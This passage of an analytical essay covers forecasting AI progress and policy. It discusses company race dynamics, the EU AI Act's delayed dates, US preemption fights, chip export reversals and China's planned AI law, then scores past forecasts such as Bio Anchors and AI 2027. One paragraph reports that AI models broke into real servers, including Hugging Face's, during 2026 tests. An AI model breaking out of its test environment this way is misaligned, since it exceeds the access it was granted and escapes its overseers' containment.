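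Anthropic's conditional commitments make sense in the second version of the game but not in the first. They amount to a promise to be careful if rivals demonstrably are, so they depend on good evidence about rivals. Outside evaluators working inside each company could supply some. Without such evidence, companies in the first version of the game could all endorse a slowdown, in statements that look the same as those of 12 September, and keep racing.

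### Does competition make companies predictable?

Many observers think AI companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, which would make their behaviour easy to forecast. Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, notes that it is hard to imagine companies restraining themselves with so much money at stake. ABC News points out that competition has driven some of the technology's leaps, and the White House doesn't want to lose the US lead over China. Spending on compute is still growing several-fold a year.

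This view has predicted written promises well. Someone who assumed in 2023 that competition would wear down unconditional commitments would have been right about Anthropic, and would have correctly expected OpenAI and Google to tie theirs to rivals' conduct. The view also explains some of the reactions to the September essay. Nvidia sells the chips, so it has an interest in speed. Its chief executive's advice was to "run as fast as you can", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026). The investor Chamath Palihapitiya suggested that the essay was a competitive move that would concentrate power at Anthropic.

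The argument from competition did worse on the events of 2026. It gave no reason to expect OpenAI to slow a flagship model in August or postpone its stock market listing, or Anthropic to put off a training run. Its supporters can answer that these delays are short and may help the companies commercially, and a delay of a few months is weak evidence against a pattern that has lasted years. But if the argument can explain both racing and pausing after the fact, it can't predict either. It can still support the conditional prediction that a company will probably race if it expects its rivals to.

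For forecasts a year or so ahead, it is still better to assume that companies will keep racing, because three years of revisions and releases support this and the exceptions are recent and small. The forecast could fail if companies copy one another, since surprises at single companies cancel out in a total only if the companies act independently. If each of four companies had a 10% chance of pausing next year, the chance that all four would pause would be one in 10,000 if they decided independently, but one in ten if they copied one another perfectly.

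## Laws and government policy

In the two-company game, each company races because it doubts that its rival will slow down. A law requiring both to slow down would remove that doubt, so anyone who predicts that the race will continue is also predicting that governments will not pass such a law.

Regulation is hard to extrapolate, judged by the three questions. A forecast assumes that governments and their priorities stay the same, but elections can change both. Accidents, lawsuits and lobbying also affect regulation from outside. There are few comparable cases, because governments have passed only a handful of laws on advanced AI. But parts of the process are fairly regular, because legislatures follow a calendar and handle thousands of bills on other subjects.

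### Dates written into law

The European Union's AI Act sets duties according to how risky an AI system is. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024, with duties starting in stages. In early summer 2026, weeks before the largest stage was due to start, EU legislators postponed some of the duties in an amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, gives the current dates.

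| Duty | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on unacceptable uses | February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Most other rules, and the start of enforcement | August 2026 | Unchanged |
| A supervised test environment in every member state | August 2026 | August 2027 |
| Rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring | August 2026 | December 2027 |
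| Rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products | August 2027 | August 2028 |

Half of the dates held, and the others slipped by 12 to 16 months. The high-risk rules slipped partly because companies had no technical standards to follow. The Commission had asked Europe's standards bodies for them in May 2023, but the bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the Commission proposed the postponement that November. A forecaster following the work on the standards would have had several months' warning.

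The same warning sign remains, because by October 2026 the standards bodies had published one of the standards and were still working on the rest. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the changes more cosmetic than real and thinks the EU has only delayed the problem. A second postponement would not be surprising.

American states also have a mixed record of putting AI laws into effect as planned. California's SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, took effect on schedule on 1 January 2026. New York's similar RAISE Act is due to follow on 1 January 2027. Colorado legislators delayed their state's broader AI Act of 2024 and then replaced it before it took effect. The replacement, passed in May 2026, is based on notices to consumers.

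Executive orders avoid the delays of legislation, but a successor can revoke them just as quickly. President Biden's October 2023 order on AI lasted less than 15 months before President Trump revoked it on his first day in office. It was easy to predict that Trump would revoke the order if he won, because the Republican platform of July 2024 had promised to repeal it. Predicting whether the order would be revoked also required knowing who would win the election.

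### The share of bills that pass

The chance that a bill becomes law depends mostly on how far it has already come. Members of the US Congress introduced more than 16,000 bills in 2023–24, and 274 became law, which is under 2%. California's governor signs about 85% of the bills that reach him.

In China, too, most ideas for laws never reach legislative review, but the bills that do usually pass eventually. *China's top legislature flags AI law research* (MLex, 2026) reports that the legislature reviewed 40 proposals in a year and adopted 24, or 60%. NPC Observer's *Year in Review* reports that in 2025 it enacted 6 new laws and made major changes to 13 others, while 15 bills were still pending. *May 2025* (Changhao, 2025) reports that 37 projects were scheduled for that year.

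Two California bills show the limits of such rates. SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive models to take precautions against catastrophic harm and to maintain the ability to shut a model down. It passed both houses in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later, after strong opposition from AI companies and some leaders of his own party. He objected that it singled out models by size and cost rather than by how people use them. A year later, he signed SB 53, a bill by the same senator that mainly requires disclosure.

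A forecaster who gave both bills the usual 85% chance of being signed would have scored worse than one who gave each 50%. The standard penalty is the squared gap between the forecast and the result, counting a signature as 1 and a veto as 0. The 85% forecasts would have scored 0.72 for SB 1047, which was vetoed, and 0.02 for SB 53, which was signed, an average of 0.37. The 50% forecasts would have averaged 0.25. Two bills are too few to discredit the base rate, but it may not fit AI bills, because they attract organised opposition and most bills the governor signs don't.

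Few forecasts of AI laws by real forecasters have been scored. The survey behind Epoch AI's review of forecasts for 2025 asked about benchmarks, revenue and public concern, but not legislation.

### Overriding the states

Since 2025 Republicans in Washington have tried repeatedly to stop states from regulating AI, and the attempts have been narrowing.

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) describes a second attempt that November, which also failed. In December, Trump signed an executive order telling the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws.

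A draft bill of June 2026 would have overridden state laws for three years, according to *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (Roll Call, 2026). The FRONTIER Act came from that draft, and *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as a stand-alone bill on audits and transparency. Its requirements would vary with the size of the developer, according to *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026).

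Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) covers the dispute up to late November. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from adding new duties for developers in only three areas: risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Lori Trahan, its leading Democratic sponsor, now wants a "floor", meaning the federal law would override weaker state laws but not stricter ones.

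A forecaster could reasonably have predicted that a new attempt at federal legislation would come every few months and that Congress would not pass it. No attempt had become law by the end of November 2026. Extending that record is riskier now because the midterm election gave Democrats control of both chambers from January, which changes who writes the bill. The election date was known years ahead, and the direction of the result was fairly predictable, since the president's party lost House seats in 18 of the 20 midterm elections from 1946 to 2022. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive but thinks a federal standard has become possible. Bills that the present Congress has not passed lapse on 3 January 2027, so the FRONTIER Act will almost certainly have to start again.

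Courts are harder to forecast than elections because nobody knows when they will rule. The Federal Trade Commission voted in July to seek comments on a statement that federal rules can override state AI laws like Colorado's. EPIC, a privacy group, replied that the commission has no such power. No court has decided the question. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI sued over Colorado's law, and the state rewrote it before any judge had ruled, so a lawsuit can change a law without a ruling.

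### Five steps one way, then four back

American rules on selling AI chips to China had the clearest trend of any AI policy, and it reversed.

| Date | Decision | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Bars the most advanced AI chips | Tighter |
| October 2023 | Adds the weaker chips that Nvidia had designed to comply | Tighter |
| December 2024 | Adds high-bandwidth memory | Tighter |
| January 2025 | Sets limits on chip exports to most of the world | Tighter |
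| April 2025 | Requires a licence for the H20, Nvidia's newest chip for China | Tighter |
| May 2025 | Drops the worldwide limits two days before companies had to comply | Looser |
| July 2025 | Promises licences for the H20, later in return for 15% of the revenue | Looser |
| December 2025 | Allows sales of the H200 in return for 25% | Looser |
| January 2026 | Writes case-by-case approval of the H200 into a formal rule | Looser |

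Suppose a forecaster in April 2025 had to say whether the next change would tighten the rules or loosen them. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for such runs, estimates the chance of a repeat after n cases in a row as

(n + 1) / (n + 2)

With n = 5, that is 6/7, or 86%. The next four changes, starting a month later, all loosened the rules. By December the US government was allowing a chip with more than six times the processing power of the one it had blocked in April.

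Counting five cases was a mistake, because Biden's government had made the first four decisions. Only the H20 licence was evidence about Trump's government, and with n = 1 the formula gives 67%. Even that is too confident, because the new government's first important decision followed the old trend, so the break was not visible. A forecaster watching for a change after the inauguration would have seen none for almost three months.

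The policy then changed because of factors outside the series. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied Trump in person, and the United States was negotiating with China over rare-earth metals, which American manufacturers need. The looser rule did not guarantee more sales, because Beijing discouraged Chinese companies from buying the H20. A forecast of chip supply therefore has to account for the decisions of both governments.

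### China's promised law

China has announced plans for an AI law for several years but has not passed one. In its plans for 2023 and 2024, the State Council, China's cabinet, listed a draft among the items it was preparing for the legislature. Geopolitechs reports that the cabinet dropped the draft from the list in 2025. A simple extrapolation from the earlier plans would have put the draft before legislators soon after they were published.

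Chinese officials resumed promising an AI law in 2026. In March the chairman of the legislature said it would step up research on AI legislation, an early stage of lawmaking. China IP Law Update's *China State Council’s 2026 Legislative Work Plan* and MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026) describe the cabinet's May plan, which put comprehensive AI legislation back on the agenda. The country's planning agency promised in July, and again on 3 November, to speed up the law.

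The November announcement had more detail. According to ifeng's *中国给AI装上“安全阀”* (2026), the agency wants safety standards that cover the whole life of an AI system, and wants developers to disclose risks, incidents and vulnerabilities. Companies would get transition periods and supervised test environments for each industry. But the Chinese news outlet Caixin noted the next day that China still has no national AI law.

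The 60% chance for a proposal under review does not apply to this law, which has not reached that stage. Four official promises in eight months show that AI law is a priority, but it was previously on the list for two years without result. Narrower rules can take effect quickly. China's interim measures on generative AI took effect four months after the public draft in 2023, and more rules of this kind are likely before a comprehensive law.

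### What an accident does

Officials in the United States and China changed what they were asking for after AI systems broke into real computers during tests in 2026. In one case, OpenAI's models got into servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic congressman, responded by asking for new wording on containment and a committee session in September. In Beijing, the planning agency's official cited the year's incidents when he called on countries to coordinate warnings and responses.

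These reactions are understandable, but nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from past laws. A forecaster would need to know how likely an accident is, how serious it would be, and how far along the relevant bill would be at the time. If an incident had happened a year earlier, there would have been no FRONTIER Act to amend. It seems possible to forecast only that if a serious accident happens while a bill is under discussion, somebody will try to add a clause about it, not whether that clause will survive.

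### Agreements between countries

For years, a forecast of no progress on rules for autonomous weapons would have been correct. Governments began discussing the weapons at the United Nations in Geneva in the mid-2010s. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, they agreed to start developing international rules, according to the Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Experts have two years to write a text, but governments have not decided whether it will be binding. The United States and Russia have both resisted binding rules.

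A year earlier, Lindy's rule would have put the chance of the talks reaching such a decision within twelve months at about 1/13, or 8%. But in 2023 governments had asked their expert group to report to a review conference in 2026, so a decision was clearly most likely that year. The schedule was better evidence of when a decision would come than the length of the stalemate, though it didn't indicate what the conference would decide.

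Voluntary declarations come much more often, and they are easier to predict because they commit signatories to little. Six countries and ten companies, among them France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November 2026. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, with no deadlines, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. In 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks. The drop from 28 countries to six should not be extrapolated, because the texts and the invitations differed.

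Leaders' statements are even less stable. TechSpot's *Trump calls AI safety concerns a "hoax"* (2026) reports that earlier in 2026 Trump called concerns about AI safety a hoax and said that a "high IQ" president was the only guardrail needed. On 20 November, a day after meeting Xi Jinping, he said the two had agreed on "joint guardrails". *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) notes that China's record of the meeting is short and gives little more detail. The AI dialogue and the channel for discussing incidents, which ifeng reports the two governments agreed on in September, may be a more solid result. Regular meetings would at least produce a series of records that someone could later study.

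### Laws that depend on AI forecasts

Forecasts of AI progress now influence governments. Days before Trump and Xi met, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that an "intelligence explosion" could threaten human survival. Forecasts of this kind used to circulate mainly among researchers. jacquesthibs notes that some readers take the warning as the journal's own opinion, and the article did not call for a slowdown.

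Policymakers have also built forecasts into the rules. Biden's order required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, more than any known model had used at the time. SB 53 uses the same number, and the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk above 10²⁵. Each threshold is a guess about where dangerous abilities will begin, and each becomes outdated quickly. If the largest training run grows fivefold a year, a threshold set at five times today's record will cover the largest model after one year, and after two years it will cover models a fifth the size of the largest. Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above the AI Act's threshold by mid-2025.

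Better methods have the opposite effect. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, a model that would have needed 10²⁵ FLOP in 2023 needs about 4 × 10²³ in 2026, far below the threshold. A fixed threshold therefore covers more companies over time while missing increasingly capable models. Developers can also plan around a known threshold, which is another example of the Lucas critique.

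Laws also change AI trends. Meta held back its multimodal Llama models from the European Union in 2024, blaming unpredictable regulation, so release dates elsewhere no longer predicted release dates there. A federal speed limit on self-improving AI, which Amodei has asked for, would directly cap how fast capabilities grow.

Expectations of new laws may affect AI development before the laws themselves do. Technology shares lost $2.5 trillion in the days after the November election, which Smith connects with what the new Congress could mean for data centres and regulation. Share prices fall for many reasons, and a few days' trading is weak evidence of a lasting change. But AI companies now depend on outside money to keep buying chips, so if investors stay nervous, computing power could grow more slowly even before the new Congress passes any bills.

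## How past forecasts of AI turned out

If Popper's conditions are a good guide, people who extrapolated measured trends should have forecast AI better than people who relied on judgement, and both groups should have been least accurate about politics and society. Enough forecast dates have now passed to check this.

The forecasts that attract the most attention are for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Nobody can score them yet because, as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points out, AGI has not arrived. But forecasters have also predicted benchmark scores, revenue and events for particular dates, and several groups have compared these predictions with what happened.

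### Four benchmarks in 2021

In August 2021 the researchers who created MATH, a test of mathematical problem-solving, ran a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind. Between 60 and 70 people predicted the best scores AI would reach on four benchmarks in each of the next four years.

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
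| Video recognition | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Recognising images altered to fool the model | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH and MMLU results fell outside the forecasters' 90% ranges. The best MATH score was 6.9% when the contest ran, and forecasters expected it to reach 52% by June 2025, nearly four years later. Models reached 50.3% in less than a year. Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record, had separately given about a 25% chance that models would beat that score by 2026.

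The forecasters had assumed roughly steady growth. Their yearly predictions for MATH were 13%, 21%, 31% and 52%, an increase of 0.5 to 0.9 log-odds a year. The best score actually rose by 2.6 log-odds by June 2022 and by another 0.8 over the following year, to 69.6%. Steady growth was a good forecast for the second year but missed the jump in the first. The forecasters also had very little data to extrapolate from, because researchers had tested only a few models on MATH.

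Forecasting got easier once the data included the jump. In July 2022 the contest's organiser published his own predictions for June 2023, and the results fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast for MATH and the 66th for MMLU.

### The biological-anchors timeline

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" was the best-known AGI forecast of the early 2020s. She took a weighted average of several guesses at how much compute it would take to train such a system, most of them based on the computation that brains do. She then projected when effective compute would grow to that amount. Her median forecast was the early 2050s.

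Scott Alexander's 2026 review *What Happened With Bio Anchors*, published on Astral Codex Ten, compares the inputs to Ajeya Cotra's Bio Anchors forecast with later Epoch AI data that John Crox had collected.

| Growth per year | Cotra's assumption | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Compute used in training | 2.8 times | 3.6 times |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.3 times | 3.0 times |
| Effective compute | 3.6 times | 10.7 times |

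On a logarithmic scale, algorithmic efficiency accounts for about three quarters of the error. The error adds up over a long forecast. Alexander puts the distance to AGI at about twelve orders of magnitude, which would take 22 years at growth of 3.6 times a year and 12 years at 10.7 times. Crox put the later rates into a 2023 version of Tom Davidson's model, which moved its date for AGI from 2043 to 2030.

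Cotra had taken her figure mainly from Hernandez and Brown's work on matching AlexNet, which implies that algorithmic efficiency grew by a factor of 1.7 a year. She lowered it because she thought researchers could improve faster on a narrow test than on the general abilities she cared about. Skipping that adjustment would have closed less than a third of the gap. Alexander's explanation is that matching AlexNet was an easy task, on which researchers had already made most of the possible gains. Cotra wrote at the time that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other part of the model.

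The blogger nostalgebraist had already warned that such a complicated model might depend on one or two rough guesses. Marius Hobbhahn, now at the safety organisation Apollo Research, had objected that Cotra used single values for quantities such as algorithmic efficiency, which made the model overconfident. The model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the median forecast at the time Alexander wrote.

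This review gives only a provisional score, because Alexander judges Cotra's date against other people's current forecasts, not against the arrival of AGI. He is also a co-author of *AI 2027*, which forecast a much earlier date. The later figure for algorithmic efficiency is one of the leftover estimates whose range is very wide. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* also objects that the hard part was estimating how much compute AGI needs, and that Cotra got this seriously wrong. Alexander had argued that the choice of anchor hardly matters, since using only the most plausible one barely changes the result. That shows the average agrees with one guess, which could still be wrong.

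### Twenty-four hours by December

On 14 January 2026, when the longest time horizon was about five hours, Cotra predicted that it would be 24 hours at the end of the year. Extending the trend since 2019 gave somewhat less than 20 hours, and she raised this a little in case the faster recent pace was real. She gave a 60% chance that the horizon would be between 15 and 40 hours.

METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for a model released in February, so the horizon had already gone through more than half the doublings she expected for the whole year. In March she called her forecast much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by December. METR's interval for the 12-hour estimate was very wide, so that measurement alone was not conclusive. But METR's November update supports her revision, because a doubling time of 3.6 months would take the horizon from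 12 hours in February to between 80 and 100 hours by the end of the year.

Cotra extrapolated carefully, but she had to choose between two growth rates and stayed close to the older one. The newer rate, a doubling every four months, would have given about 40 hours, the top of her range.

### What 421 people expected of 2025

Cotra finished third of 421 people in a survey that asked them to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025, according to results published by Epoch AI.

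| Question | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench, machine-learning problems (human expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing faults in real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
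| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were good, though OpenAI made them easier by announcing o3's scores of 24% on FrontierMath and 72% on SWE-bench Verified while the survey was open. Among the benchmarks, forecasts were furthest off on Cybench. Epoch AI read the few dozen explanations that respondents gave and thinks many respondents argued that the tasks looked hard instead of extending the trend in scores. Others thought companies would avoid publishing high scores on hacking.

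Revenue was 1.9 times the forecast, and two errors contributed about equally to the gap. The $4.7 billion starting figure was out of date, as the total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Respondents also expected revenue to grow about 3.4-fold, but it grew 4.8-fold.

These forecasters were mostly junior AI professionals who expected rapid progress, and half thought that machines would outperform people at every task by 2030. Those who gave later dates forecast the year slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. Beliefs about the distant future therefore did little to predict who would forecast the next year well.

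The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers forecasts made in 2022 by 169 people. Some were experts in particular fields and others were superforecasters, people with proven forecasting records. On 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, the two groups were equally accurate and both beat educated members of the public. Both groups underestimated AI progress and overestimated progress in climate technology.

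### AI 2027 at three quarters of its speed

Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published *AI 2027* in April 2025 and included many dated numerical predictions so that people could check it. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, two of them (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) scored each prediction by the pace of actual progress, where 1 means as fast as the scenario and 0.5 means half as fast. Their overall score was about 0.65 in February 2026 and about 0.75 by July.

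The scenario's forecasts varied widely in accuracy. It predicted that the best SWE-bench Verified score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the score reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion at the end of 2025, compared with a forecast of $18 billion. The most valuable AI company reached a valuation of $500 billion in October, four months later than forecast.

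The overall figure also depends on how the graders combine the parts. Averaging by category gave 0.58 to 0.66, while averaging individual predictions gave 0.75, and their median was 0.84. Time horizons scored 1.04 against a central path from the team's April 2025 model, but 0.66 against the line the team published, which contained an error. In August Lifland and colleagues gave a range of 0.7 to 0.9, but some of the apparent catching up may be because they had dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the SWE-bench miss. By November, they say, AI was speeding up research as much as the scenario had predicted it would five months later.

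AI 2027 described faster progress than its team thought most likely. Lifland's median date for an AI that codes better than the best people was 2030, three years later than in the scenario. It is therefore fairer to call the scenario an early but possible path, which events have followed somewhat more slowly.

AI 2027's descriptions of AI itself held up well. It predicted that assistants able to order food or add up a month's expenses would appear in 2025 but struggle to find users, while coding agents changed programmers' work. Its worst errors were about people. Public attention to AI rose much less than predicted on the survey it used as a measure, and China did not merge its AI projects under state control by mid-2026.

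### Superforecasters, experts and company leaders

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public expected the least progress. AI experts were more accurate but still expected too little, and only company leaders tended to be too optimistic. Todd suggests reading a leader's "in six months" as six to eighteen months.

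Many of the forecasts come from LEAP, a three-year survey of experts, superforecasters and the public described in Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*. Its members mostly expected AI to complete three-hour tasks with 80% success by the end of 2026, and AI did so in April. The superforecasters expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, and it was $100 billion by July.

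Todd joined the panel in August 2025 and also scored his own forecasts. He expected models to score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, which was more optimistic than most, but they reached 94% in September 2026. He expected 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a hard programming test, by the end of 2026, but models had reached 53% a year earlier. The results fell within his ranges for three of his five forecasts, and he underestimated progress in the other two. The only forecast that may have been too high was $225 billion of revenue at the leading companies.

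He gives two reasons for the errors. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster growth since 2024 would last, so he often chose a point halfway between the old trend and the new one. He had also been thinking in percentage points instead of log-odds.

### Mathematics, 28 years early

Forecasters made their largest error on mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, the median estimate was that AI would solve a famous unsolved problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for solving each of the seven Millennium Prize problems. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one of them, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. By October it had solved hundreds of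 other important open problems. *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* (Linford, 2026) reports that in November physicists affirmed the computer-checked version of an AI's proof of the Yang–Mills problem, another of the seven.

Todd had given AI a 7% chance of doing this by the end of 2027. He thought there might be a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers, as on FrontierMath, and having new ideas. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who predicted the breakthrough. The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

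Extrapolation offered little direct help here, because the number of famous problems AI solved each year was zero until the first success. A forecaster could have extended the trend in FrontierMath scores, but would still have had to judge what those scores implied about new mathematics. Erdil's warning about abilities that AI does not yet have applies to this case, though here progress was faster than expected.

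The results of expert surveys also change quickly. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, the median date in one series of surveys for machines that outperform people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047 in one year. The median for full automation of work moved from 2164 to 2116. The wording of a question alone can shift the answer by ten to fifteen years.

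### Predictions without a trend line

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in 1965 that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years, but in 1985 they still could not.

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that "people should stop training radiologists now", because deep learning would do better than they did within five years. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks this as a miss, since the number of radiologists in the United States grew by 17% from 2014 to 2023. It has also graded three promises by company leaders for 2025 as missed:

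- Dario Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code
- Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human
- Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce

Marcus published an essay called *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in March 2022. Less than four months later, the best score on the MATH benchmark reached 50.3%. But the essay gave no date or score at which progress would stop. Marcus has continued to argue that language models make things up, and they still did when he wrote about them in 2025.

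Kokotajlo's 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like* is the best-known successful forecast. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviews its claims. Kokotajlo foresaw chatbots that write notes to themselves as they reason, then agents, and then teams of agents. He expected revenue by 2023 to cover training runs costing more than $100 million, and he predicted that the largest run of 2024 would use about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. But he also expected a surge of AI propaganda, chatbots that change people's political views, and an internet split along ideological lines. None of these happened on the scale he predicted.

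Although the essay is written as a story, much of its success came from extrapolation. Nardo attributes the group's good record on capabilities to taking straight lines on logarithmic charts seriously, and the forecast for the largest training run extended such a line. The claims that failed were not based on charts of this kind.

People who doubted that AI would quickly change the economy have a better record than those who doubted that the technology would improve. In autumn 2025 the newsletter Understanding AI reported that Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, expected the "year of agents" to take a decade. Karpathy pointed out that neither computers nor the iPhone caused a visible jump in economic output, because people adopted them gradually. Similarly, manufacturers began selling electric motors in the 1880s, but factories did not use them widely until the 1920s, because owners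 first had to redesign buildings laid out around a single steam-driven shaft.

In October 2026, Todd still found no large effects on total output or employment. That supports the sceptics so far, although most forecasters, including Todd, had expected the same. The sceptics compare AI with past technologies, which partly meets the condition of recurrence, but electricity and computers are only two cases. It is too early to test their stronger claim, that the delay will last for decades.

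### Comparing like with like

The famous failures of judgement are a biased sample. AI Forecast Ledger records what it calls the "loudest" predictions, which tend to be extreme. By August 2026 it had settled five of its twelve predictions, and the only one that had come true was Eliezer Yudkowsky's, that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The famous successes are a biased sample too. People still read Kokotajlo's 2021 essay because much of it came true, and nobody has graded the forgotten scenarios.

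*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that Armstrong and Sotala (2015) examined a systematic collection of 95 predictions of when AI would arrive, and found the experts' predictions "indistinguishable from non-expert predictions and past failed predictions". This is good evidence against expert judgement about distant dates, but it doesn't show that extrapolation would have done better.

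Vague wording lets graders reach opposite verdicts on the same events. Hinton predicted that software would read scans better than people, but his grade in the ledger is based on how many radiologists were employed. A grader could compare accuracy instead. The ledger lists Altman's prediction about agents in 2025 as a miss, while Lifland and Kokotajlo rated as fairly accurate their own statement that coding agents would function more like employees that year. Counting hits and misses also leaves out how large the errors were. By Todd's rule of thumb, a leader's promise tends to come true up to a year late, while the researchers' median for mathematics was 28 years off.

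Most of the extrapolations above covered one or two years, while the famous judgements covered five to thirty. A fair test needs the same question, date and information, which is possible with FrontierMath. When Todd forecast a score of 32% for the end of 2026, the record was about 27%. Extending the average rise in log-odds since November 2024 would have given 96% by September 2026. Starting from December 2024 instead, after the first reasoning models had raised the score, would have given 76%. The actual score was 94%.

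Either line would have been far closer than the panel's forecast. The test has two flaws. It relies on log-odds, which many forecasters were not using at the time. Epoch AI also corrected faulty problems in 2026, which raised the maximum possible score. That maximum may have been as low as 67% before the correction, though even 67% is about twice Todd's forecast.

The Forecasting Research Institute made a similar extrapolation in advance, using its test of forecasting skill, ForecastBench. The test uses the average squared error, so lower scores are better. In October 2025, the institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* put the best AI 0.017 behind superforecasters. AI had improved by 0.015 over the previous year, and the institute estimated that it would catch up in November 2026, with a range from January 2026 to November 2027. According to the institute's *AI models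 have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, several systems had probably caught up by about July 2026, some four months before the estimated date.

These cases are not independent, so together they provide much less evidence than the same number of independent cases would. The forecasts by Cotra and by Todd and his fellow panellists were all too low partly because growth sped up with the arrival of reasoning models in 2024. If progress had stalled that year, the same people using the same methods would all have forecast too much progress.

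### Which way the errors went

Where past measurements exist, extrapolating from them has usually been more accurate than judging how hard a task looks. The errors in these extrapolations depended mostly on the growth rate the forecaster assumed.

| Assumption | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed training method | OpenAI's prediction of GPT-4's loss | Accurate |
| The older growth rate continues | Cotra's time horizon for 2026 | Too slow |
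| The latest growth rate continues | AI matching superforecasters | Slightly too slow |
| Growth is about to level off | The plateau model of February 2026 | Too slow within days |
| Growth speeds up sharply | *AI 2027* | Too fast until at least mid-2026 |
| A one-off burst continues | OpenAI's compute trend of 2018 | Far too fast |

The recent extrapolations mostly missed an acceleration, but raising every forecast to correct for this would be risky. *AI 2027* assumed acceleration and overshot on most measures for more than a year, and growth in compute fell below the 2018 trend. Forecasters who had good data and extended it correctly still went wrong in both directions, because they could not tell from past values which rate would hold.

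Forecasters have predicted society and politics badly with either method. Survey respondents overestimated growth in public concern about AI by a factor of at least five, and *AI 2027* made its largest error on the same subject. Nardo notes that *AI 2027* is less precise than Kokotajlo's 2021 essay, even though a team spent months on it and looked only two years ahead. Kokotajlo wrote his essay over a weekend and looked five years ahead. Nardo thinks the scenario was less precise because politics now shapes more of what happens in AI, and government reactions cannot be predicted from a logarithmic chart.
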